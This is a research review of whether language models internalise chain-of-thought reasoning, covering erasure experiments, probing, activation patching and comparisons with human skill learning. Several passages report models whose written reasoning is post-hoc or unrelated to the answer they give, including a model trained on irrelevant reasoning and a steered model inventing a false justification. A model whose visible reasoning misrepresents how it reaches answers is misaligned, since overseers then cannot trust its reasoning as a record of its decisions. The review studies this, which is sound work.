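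In another of the paper's experiments, four-layer networks were trained to write only some of the running results. Accuracy stayed at chance when they wrote every second result or fewer, and rose only when they wrote all of them. The researchers present this as evidence that written steps help only when their number grows with the input. But the number of steps also grows with the input when a network writes every second result. Four layers can track 30 rearrangements, so they can easily combine two new ones with the previous result. More likely, the networks had too few intermediate results to learn from.

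Reinforcement learning made no difference to how well the networks performed once their written steps were erased. The researchers trained networks on lists of 32, rewarding only correct final answers. After training, the networks solved 71% to 80% of the lists with written steps and fewer than 2% without them.

### Erasing the reasoning of larger models

In the A5 task, open models received a description of an object with 60 possible orientations, a list of four to 16 rotations, and a table showing where each rotation leads. They had to name the object's final orientation. When Qwen3-32B could reason in writing, it answered correctly for 62% of lists of four rotations and 29% of lists of eight. Its accuracy fell to about chance when filler replaced its reasoning.

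This result agrees with the theorem, but the theorem explains little of it. Combining four rotations takes only two rounds of pairing, and Qwen3-32B has dozens of layers. The model also fell to chance when the researchers changed the table so that the rotations combined like addition modulo 60, for which a constant-depth method exists. (The model saw only the names of orientations, so it would have had to notice the pattern.) On a simpler task of counting marked items in a text, where the ceiling is again 100%, erasing the reasoning lowered its accuracy by two points on the shortest texts and 80 on the longest. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on the tasks with a ceiling of 100%, and they acknowledge they were wrong. The necessity theorem limits how much accuracy can survive erasure, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum.

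The researchers also erased reasoning on two mathematics benchmarks with unknown ceilings. They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on MATH-500, and Qwen3-32B alone on AIME. After each model wrote its reasoning, they replaced the contents of the thinking block, closed the block, and made the model give its final answer without reopening it. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, 69 points on the 2025 AIME and 82 points on the 2024 AIME.

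After erasure, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model did best. The paper attributes these successes to problems that need no serial computation. But a forward pass through dozens of layers can do a fair amount of serial computation, and a model may also have memorised some answers to such a well-known benchmark.

Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its individual tokens did as much damage as erasing it. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 AIME, the model solved 33% of the problems, and that half already contained the correct answer for 38%. The last run seems mostly to find the answer in the text and copy it. Erasing the reasoning removes both the answer and the working, so the model has to solve the whole problem again in a single run.

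A model trained to rely on written steps has had little practice at working without them. When the small networks were trained to write out their steps for addition modulo 60, their accuracy fell to chance once the researchers erased the steps. Networks of the same design that had learned to answer directly solved the task perfectly, even with 128 numbers. So Qwen3-32B's loss of 82 points on AIME shows how much it relies on its written reasoning there, but not how well the same network could do if trained to answer without it.

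Erasure could still help track one model during training. If reasoning were moving into the parameters, accuracy after erasure should rise. He et al. evaluated Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 after 45 and 255 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy after erasure fell from 27% to 19%, but accuracy with full reasoning also fell, from 85% to 78%, so there was no gain in written reasoning that could have moved into the parameters.

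### Tasks of limited length

The ceiling theorems describe what happens as inputs grow while the model stays the same. They apply to "sufficiently long" inputs, but the theory gives no figure for that length for any real model. On shorter inputs, a task that is maximally serial in theory may be quite easy. Eight layers were enough to track about 110 rearrangements, and a model with dozens of layers could in principle track millions by combining them in pairs.

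Benchmark questions such as school word problems or chains of three facts need only a few dependent steps, so the theorems don't rule out a model internalising those steps. They also don't rule out the multiplication that GPT-2 Small learned to do without written steps, because multiplication is in TC0 for numbers of any length. Success on these tasks depends on whether the particular network has enough layers and width, and whether training finds a method that fits within them.

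Models that repeat their layers, as Astra reportedly does, can do more sequential computation before they write anything. Sheffield and colleagues calculate such a model's depth by multiplying the depth of one repetition by the number of repetitions. They estimate that doubling depth this way matches years of growth in ordinary models, whose depth has increased slowly. A fixed number of repetitions doesn't take a model beyond TC0, but it could let the model do longer tasks before writing.

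### A different reason for written steps

Written steps may also help for reasons unrelated to depth, which could explain why models lose so much accuracy without them on tasks that need little depth. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing among N possible answers and derive an error proportional to N^(2/d) × D^(−1/d), where D is the number of training examples and d is the number of independent ways the inputs can vary. Written steps replace one large choice with several small ones, whose errors add up.

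When d = 4 and there are 64 possible answers, the error of answering at once is proportional to √64 = 8. Three successive choices among four options also lead to 64 answers, but their combined error is proportional to 3 × √4 = 6. Six choices between two options give 6 × √2, or about 8.5, so splitting the problem too finely produces a slightly larger error than answering at once.

The evidence for this account is fairly indirect. Nadgir and colleagues confirmed the effect of the number of options in image classification and on artificial data. For language models, they showed that Qwen3-32B is more certain of the next token in a worked solution than of an answer it must give immediately. We would also expect this if written steps mainly provided depth. Their formulas also only give bounds on the error, so they can't predict exact scores.

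If the account is right, however, the CoT gap can shrink without any internalisation. With d = 4, training on 16 times as many examples halves both errors in the example above, from 8 and 6 to 4 and 3, so the gap falls from 2 to 1.

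## What do a model's internal activations add?

Activations can help distinguish between rival explanations of a high no-CoT score, because researchers can search them for the intermediate values that a step-by-step method would produce, and then change those values.

### Reading a value and changing it

Take the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, where the model has to give A. The intermediate value B is 5 and the answer is 6. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read B from the model's activations. Researchers build one in four steps:

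1. They write thousands of problems of the same form with different numbers, so they know B in each.
2. They run the model on every problem and save the activations from one layer at one token.
3. They train the probe to predict B from those activations. A linear probe gives each possible digit a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and picks the digit with the highest score.
4. They test the probe on new problems.

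If the probe does much better than guessing, B is decodable at that layer and token. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could find the 2 and the 3 in the activations and add them itself. Even a simple probe can memorise its training examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, called a control task, in which the probe is trained on random labels. If it learns those well too, its success on the real labels is weaker evidence that the activations encode B.

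Activation patching tests whether the model uses the value. Researchers run the model on a second problem in which B is 4, save the activations that seem to hold B, and paste them into the run on the first problem. If the model relies on them, its answer should change from 6 to 5. Random damage might also change the answer, but it wouldn't reliably change it to 5.

Probing and patching can disagree. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the broader category a concept belongs to was often decodable from Qwen3-14B's activations, but changing the activations along the directions that encoded the category only weakly affected the model's words. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches both ways in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image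 that showed the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes could recover little of the count there. So a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses a value, and the value may still be present when a probe fails.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe for the final answer may pick up the token the model is about to write instead of a decision it has already reached. A model that is about to write "6" must represent "6" somewhere, however it arrived at that answer, so probing for intermediate values is more informative than probing for the answer.

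### Told to skip the steps, or trained to

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, used probes to compare two models that answered without written steps. One was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary model that Yu told to answer directly. The other was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Deng and colleagues had trained on word problems while gradually removing the written steps.

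Both models had to solve chains of equations such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1. Yu generated 2,000 versions with different numbers, keeping every variable's value between 0 and 19. For each layer and each step, Yu used a separate probe to predict the step's value from the layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Yu trained the probes on 1,600 of the problems and tested them on the other 400.

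In Qwen, the first value and the final answer were decodable in the later layers, but the intermediate values were barely decodable when there was more than one. In Mistral, the values began to appear in order. The second began to appear at about layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step ones. In five-step problems, the model reached its final layer before the last two values appeared.

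Yu concluded that the trained model calculated step by step, while Qwen probably guessed from experience. But Qwen's accuracy is hard to explain if it was guessing.

| Model | Steps | Original | Equations reversed | Values divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, told to skip steps | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen, told to skip steps | 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen, told to skip steps | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |
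| Mistral, trained to skip steps | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, trained to skip steps | 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| Mistral, trained to skip steps | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |

Qwen got 65% of the five-step problems right with random numbers, whereas guessing among 20 values would be right about 5% of the time, so it must have calculated something. It may have updated a running total as it read each line, which would put the intermediate values at earlier tokens, where Yu didn't look. By the last token it would need only the final total. This would also explain why reversing the equations lowered accuracy so much, since the model then reads "A = B − 1" before it can calculate B.

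The token position at which activations are examined can matter a great deal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, represented the rhyme word "rabbit" at the line break before the second line. Changing the representation there changed that line's last word, while changing it at other tokens had no effect. Yu also averaged Qwen's activations over pairs of layers and ran the model at reduced numerical precision, either of which might have hidden a weak signal.

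The result for Mistral is better evidence of step-by-step computation, though Yu didn't patch any of the values to check that the model used them. The training also didn't make Mistral robust. Reversing the equations cut its accuracy on three-step problems from 78% to 14%, and the probes could no longer find the intermediate values. Qwen2.5 models that wrote out their steps, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, got nearly 100% in every format.

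The comparison also can't show how much of the difference came from training, because Qwen is ten times the size of Mistral. Probing the same Mistral model before and after its training would have been more informative.

### When does the answer form?

Two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other about whether a model already has its answer when it starts writing out its reasoning.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic problems like A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. They trained a separate probe for every layer, token and variable, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5.

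Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its steps, the best probe correctly predicted the final answer in only 17.9% of problems. Probes for five of the nine models tested scored exactly 17.8%, which suggests that they were just predicting the most common digit. Once a model was writing its steps, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that models work out the answer as they write.

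In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages as the probe. They evaluated the probe by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, which is 0.5 for guessing.

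The table averages the results over the five models.

| Task | Example | Gain in accuracy from written steps | Probe AUC before the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Did someone at Iwo Jima use an iPhone? | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Social judgements | Is it appropriate to keep things clean? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sports | Could Kylian Mbappé go in studs up? | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

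On the first two tasks, the model's answer was almost completely predictable before it had written any reasoning. The researchers then steered the model by pushing its activations along the probe's direction as it wrote. This reversed the answer often, and more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did. In one case, a steered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

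The conflict is more likely to come from the tasks than from the models, since both studies included a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Spotting an iPhone at Iwo Jima takes little more than recognising that it doesn't belong there, whereas the arithmetic problems require a sum that depends on another sum. The probes did worst on logical deduction, which is the closest of the four tasks to arithmetic. Kudo and colleagues make the same point about an earlier version of the study.

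But how much written steps help is only a rough guide to when the answer forms. Written steps helped almost as much on sports questions as on logic questions, yet the sports answers were much easier to decode in advance. Of the five models, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from written steps on logic (24 points), but it also had the highest AUC on that task (0.878).

The measures also differ. An AUC of 0.75 on a yes-or-no question counts as a partial success, while Kudo and colleagues counted a value as formed only when a probe identified the right digit more than 90% of the time.

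The interventions differ even more, and each favours its own study's conclusion. Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, so they may have altered the reasoning as the model wrote it instead of a decision made beforehand. They reply that the written reasoning sometimes stayed correct while the answer changed. Kudo and colleagues patched activations from the question but kept the text of the written steps fixed, so the model could still read "B = 5" there, which made it likely to give the original answer. A fairer test for both would change the activations only at the end of the question and then let the model write freely.

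An answer that can be decoded early isn't necessarily final. When Cox and colleagues replaced a correct chain of reasoning with a misleading one, every model changed its answers on more than half of the anachronism questions. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length, steering the activations had almost no effect, even on anachronism questions, where the AUC for decoding the answer was still above 0.9.

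### The effect of the expected format

Kudo and colleagues also varied how much Qwen2.5-7B had to write. The problems had the same form, with B as the intermediate value and A as the answer. The middle columns show the best probe accuracy before the model wrote anything.

| What the model writes | A decodable in advance | B decodable in advance | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in full | 17.9% | 50.5% | 100% |
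| Only the intermediate results | 34.8% | 69.7% | 99.5% |
| Only the answer | 40.8% | 69.1% | 77.8% |

The model seems to compute more in advance when it is about to write less. So if the answer is missing from a model's activations before it writes out its steps, that doesn't show the model couldn't have computed it by then, because it may compute the answer while writing the steps instead.

When the model wrote only the answer, B was decodable in 79% of problems and A in 81% by the time it replied, close to its accuracy of 78%. One would expect this if the model calculated B and then used it to find A. However, the patching experiments covered only the version with every step written out. In that version, patching the part of the question that gives B had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote for B, even though B had been decodable in half of the problems. The model appears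 to have started on B while reading, then worked it out from scratch while writing the steps.

### The same model on easy and hard questions

Keeping the model and the type of answer fixed gives a cleaner test of whether the task explains the difference. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater*, testing DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option questions from MMLU, which mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA.

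One study tracked a model's answer as it wrote its reasoning by using a probe of its activations, interrupting it and making it choose, and asking a second model whether the text so far had settled on an option. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between how fast the probe and the second model improved was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

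Forced answers, which need no probe, showed the same pattern. This suggests that the pattern did not arise simply because the probes were trained on MMLU and worked less well on other questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance, and its answer became decodable mostly in the second half of its reasoning.

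Mathematics problems show a similar split. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning at various points and asked for the answer. They measured the share of problems a model answered correctly when the visible reasoning did not already contain the answer, then averaged that share over all cutoff points. In English, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 on grade-school problems and 0.03 on AIME problems.

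This is used as a measure of latent reasoning, but a model can also score well by finishing a calculation whose earlier steps are already written out. With none of the reasoning visible, accuracy on the English grade-school problems was only about 20%.

Decisions about what to do can also form early or late. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often decode whether a reasoning model would use a tool before it began to reason, and steering changed that decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model would act only about as well as a text-only classifier through the first three-quarters of the reasoning (AUC 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.63). The probe's AUC reached 0.976 only at the end. Text-only baselines are valuable because a probe can use a word such as "iPhone" to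 predict the answer without having learned anything about the model's decisions.

None of these early answers is by itself evidence of internalised reasoning, because most of them require little reasoning.

### Tracing two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas is stronger evidence of latent reasoning, because Lindsey and colleagues traced the intermediate value, Texas, from where it arises to the answer. They built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million features, each active for a fairly recognisable concept, and used it to graph which features influence which others. In the graph, the features for Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin.

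The substitute only approximates the real model, so they tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. To change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, they swapped in California features from a matching question about Oakland. Swapping in features for places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

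Claude also had a shortcut to Austin that ran alongside the two steps. A single correct answer can therefore come partly from reasoning and partly from association, and there may be no clear way to say which of the two the model "really" used. The researchers say the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes, so we can't infer from the Dallas case how often Claude reasons this way.

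The survey *Opening the Black Box* describes work by Biran and colleagues on questions that models get wrong. They found that a model often identifies the middle fact too late, when few layers remain for the second step. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one gives the model more layers to process them, and this corrected some of the errors.

### Correct answers after irrelevant reasoning

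Liu and Williams-King's team tried to create internalised reasoning by training OLMo-3-7B on 5,000 examples per task in which the written reasoning was unrelated to the question. For instance, a question about how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate came with reasoning about calendar dates and then the correct answer. In the examples they print, the trained model writes about an unrelated problem and still answers correctly.

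One test for internalised reasoning compared the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning with its probability after irrelevant reasoning of the same length. The two probabilities became more alike during training, as the researchers had predicted. But the model's own reasoning was already irrelevant by then, so the test mostly replaced one irrelevant passage with another.

The score also uses the model's answer whether or not it is correct, so a model that guesses 12 with 30% probability after either passage would look just as "internalised" as one that works out the right answer. This matters because the researchers found it hard to keep accuracy high during this training. They also didn't examine the activations, so they can't rule out that the model learned a shortcut from questions to answers. The experiment shows that readable reasoning can be unrelated to the answer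 that follows it, and it provides test cases for detecting this, but it can't show that the model carried out the missing steps internally.

### What would a convincing demonstration need?

To show that a model has internalised a skill, researchers would need evidence for three claims:

1. The intermediate value is present in the activations when the model answers without writing it.
2. Changing that value changes the answer in the way the proposed method predicts.
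3. The mechanism appears during the training that supposedly internalised the skill, and not in a copy trained without the written steps.

The Dallas study supports the first two claims but has no evidence on the third. The closest to a full demonstration is in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), which analyses a tiny two-layer network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers through Deng and colleagues' method of gradually removing the written steps. It got 100% of the products right, while the same network trained only on questions and answers got under 1%.

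The researchers looked for the running sum of each column, including the carry. In 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408. Probes read these column sums much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. The successful network's first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier tokens, and its second layer collects the pairs that each column needs.

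This procedure differs from the one the network had practised in writing, since the written working for 12 × 34 never includes the column sum of 10.

To test cause and effect, Bai and colleagues changed digits in the question and checked which answer digits changed. The successful network had the right dependencies, while the failed one lacked some. Changing a column sum inside the network would be a stricter test. If the tens-column sum in 12 × 34 went from 10 to 20, the tens digit should stay at 0, but the carry should rise from 1 to 2 and the answer should change from 408 to 508.

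They also trained a network with no written working, but with an extra objective that rewarded it for making the column sums decodable. It learned to multiply perfectly, which is good evidence that the earlier network failed because it lacked those sums. The result also means that finding the sums in a finished model wouldn't prove that the model had learned from written steps.

For the same reason, watching a mechanism appear during training isn't enough. *Opening the Black Box* describes small transformers that first memorise combinations of facts and then, much later and without written reasoning, replace this with a general method for chaining them, a change known as grokking.

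When training removes written reasoning steps in stages, researchers can examine the network after each stage. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a network learns the parity of k hidden bits in log₂ k stages, so eight bits take three. Probing and patching at those points would show whether the network starts to use a value internally as that value disappears from the text. The same test on a commercial model would require saved versions from throughout its training and a second copy trained without written reasoning, which only the company that built it could provide.

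## How far does the comparison with human practice hold?

Researchers often explain internalised reasoning by comparing the model to a person who has practised a skill. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method mirrors how people who have thoroughly internalised a concept skip explicit reasoning, "directly leaping to conclusions". Tsilivis and colleagues describe a teenager learning to drive, who first learns the pedals and steering separately, then combines them on the road, and after much repetition may drive without thinking about either. Yu, Xu and colleagues make the same comparison in Kahneman's terms, as distilling "System 2 into System 1".

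With practice, people can perform a task quickly and with little effort, which psychologists call automaticity. But psychologists disagree about what practice does to a person's reasoning. It may compress the steps into fewer, faster ones, or people may stop carrying out the steps and remember the answers instead. Either could also explain a model's score without chain-of-thought.

### Compressing the steps

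Deng and colleagues describe the brain as "compiling" deliberate reasoning into automatic thinking, an idea they take from the psychologist John Anderson. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), Anderson proposed that a learner first recalls and interprets facts about a skill one by one, and that practice then turns these facts into if-then rules that apply directly.

Anderson followed a student through a set of geometry exercises. One textbook rule said that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. When he first needed this rule, he kept repeating its wording, lost track of what he had worked out, and matched the sides and angles one at a time. A few problems later he saw "right off the top of my head" that it applied. He was faster, no longer recited the rule, and seemed to apply it in one step.

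Anderson explains such changes by two processes, which he illustrates with dialling a telephone number:

1. At first, one rule dials the first digit of any number, and another dials whichever digit comes next.
2. Composition merges rules that follow each other. The merged rule dials two digits at once and still works for any number, but the person has to keep the number in mind.
3. Proceduralisation builds the facts into the rule. If the person often calls Mary, the rule becomes "to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3".
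4. After more of both, a single rule dials all of Mary's number, 432-2815.

If each round of composition merges neighbouring pairs of steps, seven steps become four, then two, then one. But a person can compress only so much, because everything a merged rule depends on must fit in working memory at once.

The last rule is fast because it has lost its generality and works only for Mary's number. Anderson mentions people who can dial a number but can no longer say what it is. So compressing a procedure can produce something that looks very much like a memorised answer.

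### Remembering the answers

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argued that automatic performance is memory retrieval. Children first add by counting, which is slow but reliable. Each time they solve a sum, they store another memory of it with its answer. When the sum comes up again, they can use either the remembered answer or the one they get by counting. Eventually memory becomes reliable enough that they stop counting.

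On this view, the procedure doesn't have to change at all. Adults can still add by counting if they want to.

The two views differ most clearly on new problems. Practice that speeds up a general procedure, which Logan calls process-based learning, should also help with problems the person has never seen, while practice that stores answers to particular problems, which he calls item-based learning, should help only with those problems. Anderson's theory allows for both, since a merged rule can be general until proceduralisation ties it to one number.

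### Counting through the alphabet

Most adults learned basic sums decades ago, so researchers use an unfamiliar task, alphabet arithmetic, to watch them learn. Participants see an equation such as E + 5 = K and decide whether it is true. At first they count five letters on from E (F, G, H, I, J), compare J with K, and answer "false".

Response times show that people are counting. According to Logan, each extra letter typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds, on top of about a second for the rest of the task. At 450 milliseconds per letter, adding 2 takes about 1.9 seconds and adding 5 takes about 3.3 seconds.

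In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Logan and Klapp (1991) trained people for 12 sessions to judge whether sums such as A + 2 = C were true. Each person practised 80 equations, which combined ten letters with the numbers 2 to 5 in true and false versions, and saw each equation 72 times. Response time initially rose by 486 ms for each increase of 1 in the number added, but by the end of training it rose by only 45 ms. People who silently recited the alphabet needed about 115 ms per letter, so Logan and Klapp concluded that participants could no longer be counting.

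Logan also fitted the curve RT = a + bN^(−c) to these data, where RT is the response time in milliseconds and N is how many times the equation has appeared. For true equations that add 2, the best fit was 384 + 2,052 × N^(−0.317). This gives about 2.4 seconds on the first appearance, 1.4 on the tenth and 0.9 on the 72nd. Most of the gain comes early, as it does with almost every skill that psychologists have studied. But Logan acknowledges that most theories of skill, including Anderson's, predict a curve of this shape for average times, so the speed-up alone doesn't favour retrieval.

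The better evidence came from a thirteenth session, in which people trained on A to J had to work with K to T, and the other way round. This is like testing a model on new questions. The time per letter rose from close to zero in the previous session to about 400 ms. Logan took the rise as evidence that people had learned particular answers rather than a faster way of counting.

In another experiment, Logan and Klapp had people memorise six alphabet sums by rote. After one session, these people had reached the same degree of automaticity as those who had practised for 12 sessions. How fast people learned depended on how often each sum appeared, not on how many sums there were. Whether they learned by doing the task or by trying to remember the facts made no important difference.

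Someone who instantly confirms that A + 2 = C may never have had to count through the letters, and the same is true of a model that answers at once.

### Or just faster counting?

During the 12 sessions, people suddenly got faster at adding 5. Several said they had memorised these sums on purpose because those sums were the hardest. Logan, who was a pilot participant, used psychologists' names to memorise them, remembering G + 5 = L as "Gordon Logan".

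This makes the 45 ms figure harder to interpret, because a few memorised sums can lower the measured time per letter even when the person counts for all the others. Suppose adding 2, 3 and 4 takes 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds, which is 200 ms per letter, and recalling a memorised answer for adding 5 takes 1.3 seconds. A straight line fitted to all four times rises by only 110 ms per letter, although the person still solves three-quarters of the problems by counting.

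In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues repeated the training with 19 people over 25 sessions. They then ran a second experiment in which people also had to add 6. The table shows how many milliseconds each extra letter added.

| Experiment | Numbers added | Session 1 | Session 12 | Session 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
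| Logan and Klapp | 2 to 5 | 486 | 45 | – |
| Thevenot and colleagues, first | 2 to 5 | 472 | 163 | 108 |
| The same, without the largest | 2 to 4 | 536 | 286 | 217 |
| Thevenot and colleagues, second | 2 to 6 | 441 | 163 | – |
| The same, without the largest | 2 to 5 | 487 | 236 | – |

In the second experiment, the sudden drop in response times moved from adding 5 to adding 6. This suggests that people memorise whichever problems take the most counting. With the largest number excluded, the time per letter was still well above the 115 ms needed to recite one, even after 25 sessions. Thevenot and colleagues estimate from Logan and Klapp's graph that participants took about 125 ms per letter when adding 2, 3 or 4, which is slow enough for counting.

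Thevenot and colleagues conclude that practice makes counting faster and doesn't replace it with retrieval. Their data leave counting possible but don't rule out retrieval. If people still counted at the original 536 ms per letter on 40% of trials and remembered the answer on the rest, the average would be about 214 ms per letter, almost exactly what they found after 25 sessions. They also allow that people may mix the two strategies.

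Averages also hide that people used different methods after the same practice. In the first experiment, six of the 19 participants never showed the drop at the largest number, and at the end their times still rose by 265 ms per letter. Six others showed the drop consistently once it had appeared, and three of them later seemed to memorise the sums that added 4 as well.

The poor results on new letters remain the best evidence for retrieval, and Thevenot and colleagues leave explaining them to future work. One possible explanation is that counting gets faster only for the letters people have practised. Campbell and Chen, in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, mention earlier evidence that practising B + 3 also speeds up B + 2, which uses part of the same sequence. Someone who has counted from A to J thousands of times might go through those letters quickly and still be slow from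 K to T. Separating this from retrieval would require testing unpractised sums within the practised letters.

### Do adults remember that 3 + 2 = 5?

Researchers have a similar dispute about how people do ordinary sums. Thevenot and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which response times rose by about 400 ms for each unit of the smaller number in six-year-olds, but by only 20 ms in adults. Counting explains the children's times. The study treated 20 ms as too fast for counting and proposed that adults normally remember the answer, but count on the 5% of trials when memory fails. If they count at the children's speed, this gives the adult figure exactly, since 5% of 400 ms is 20 ms.

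It could also mean that adults count every time at 20 ms per step. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggested in 2013 that adults solve very small sums by counting so quickly that they don't notice. Thevenot and Barrouillet defend this view in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (2020) against a 2018 review by Chen and Campbell, who had found no good reason to give up the retrieval theory.

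The main evidence for fast counting is that adults' response times rise steadily with the size of the numbers when both are between 1 and 4. For larger sums, up to 10, the times don't rise. Thevenot and Barrouillet argue that the fast procedure works only with numbers up to about four because attention can hold only about that many items at once. Showing the plus sign 150 ms before the numbers also helps people add, while showing the multiplication sign early doesn't help them multiply. This would make sense if the plus sign triggers a procedure, while people recall products from memory.

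Chen and Campbell replied that a model of memory retrieval, in which similar sums interfere with each other, also predicts the rise for very small numbers. They also doubted that the boundary at 4 is real. Thevenot and Barrouillet objected that the boundary disappears only if one leaves out sums to 9 and 10, and that the retrieval model wrongly predicts a similar rise for the larger sums. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, also considered the evidence for retrieval inconclusive.

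Campbell and Chen also tested whether practice on one sum transfers to others. In three experiments with 108 people, practising a sum such as 4 + 3 did not speed up 4 + 2 or 4 + 1, although counting up from 4 to 7 passes through both of those answers. This is evidence against counting, because similar practice does transfer in alphabet arithmetic. But alphabet arithmetic is new to people, whereas adults who already count at 20 ms per step would have little room to get faster.

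Even for 3 + 2, which nearly every adult has solved thousands of times, researchers have not been able to tell from response times whether people compute the answer or remember it. Asking people doesn't help much either, because very fast counting would feel just like remembering.

### What counts as practice for a model?

A person practising alphabet arithmetic does the counting themselves. In Logan's theory, paying attention to a problem is enough to store a memory of it, so people learn from each problem they solve. A language model learns only during training, mostly from text that people or other programs wrote. If that text contains "36 + 59 = 95", training makes the model more likely to write "95" after "36 + 59 =", whether or not it has ever worked out the sum. Learning this way is closer to what Logan and Klapp's rote memorisers did than to a driver's months of practice.

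Reinforcement learning is more like practice, because the model writes its own solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. But people also have a reason to shorten what they do, because counting is slow and tedious. They seem to memorise the longest counts first, which saves the most time. Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't favour shorter solutions. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 this way in non-thinking mode, its written solutions became longer. Deng and colleagues got their models to stop writing steps by deleting the steps from the training examples, which a teacher might do but which doesn't happen through practice alone.

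Tsilivis and colleagues also require the slow and fast versions to be the same kind of network, because "a single brain is reconfigured" when a person internalises a skill. This part of the comparison fits a network that gradually stops writing its steps, but not Deng and colleagues' 2023 method, which trains separate networks.

### Response time and effort

The comparison fails most clearly on response time. A person who counts through the alphabet takes longer to solve "E + 5" than "E + 2". A standard model that must answer immediately runs the same layers for both, and Tsilivis and colleagues' formal example assumes that the time for one pass depends only on the length of the prompt, which is the same for these two problems. The model would therefore take equally long on both before any training, and would still do so afterwards whether it counted, remembered or guessed.

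Researchers can measure accuracy instead of response time and see how it changes as problems need more steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered famous competition problems, its accuracy didn't fall as the number of steps grew, which was a sign of recall. But flat accuracy is ambiguous when it is close to 100%, because the model may be computing the answers easily within its layers, as it might when counting five letters. Probing the model's internal activations can sometimes help distinguish recall from computation.

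When a model writes out its steps, the number of tokens is a fairly good counterpart to human response time, because longer problems usually need more tokens. Training that removes the steps is designed to stop the token count from rising with problem length, so a flat token count is not evidence of what the model has learned to do instead.

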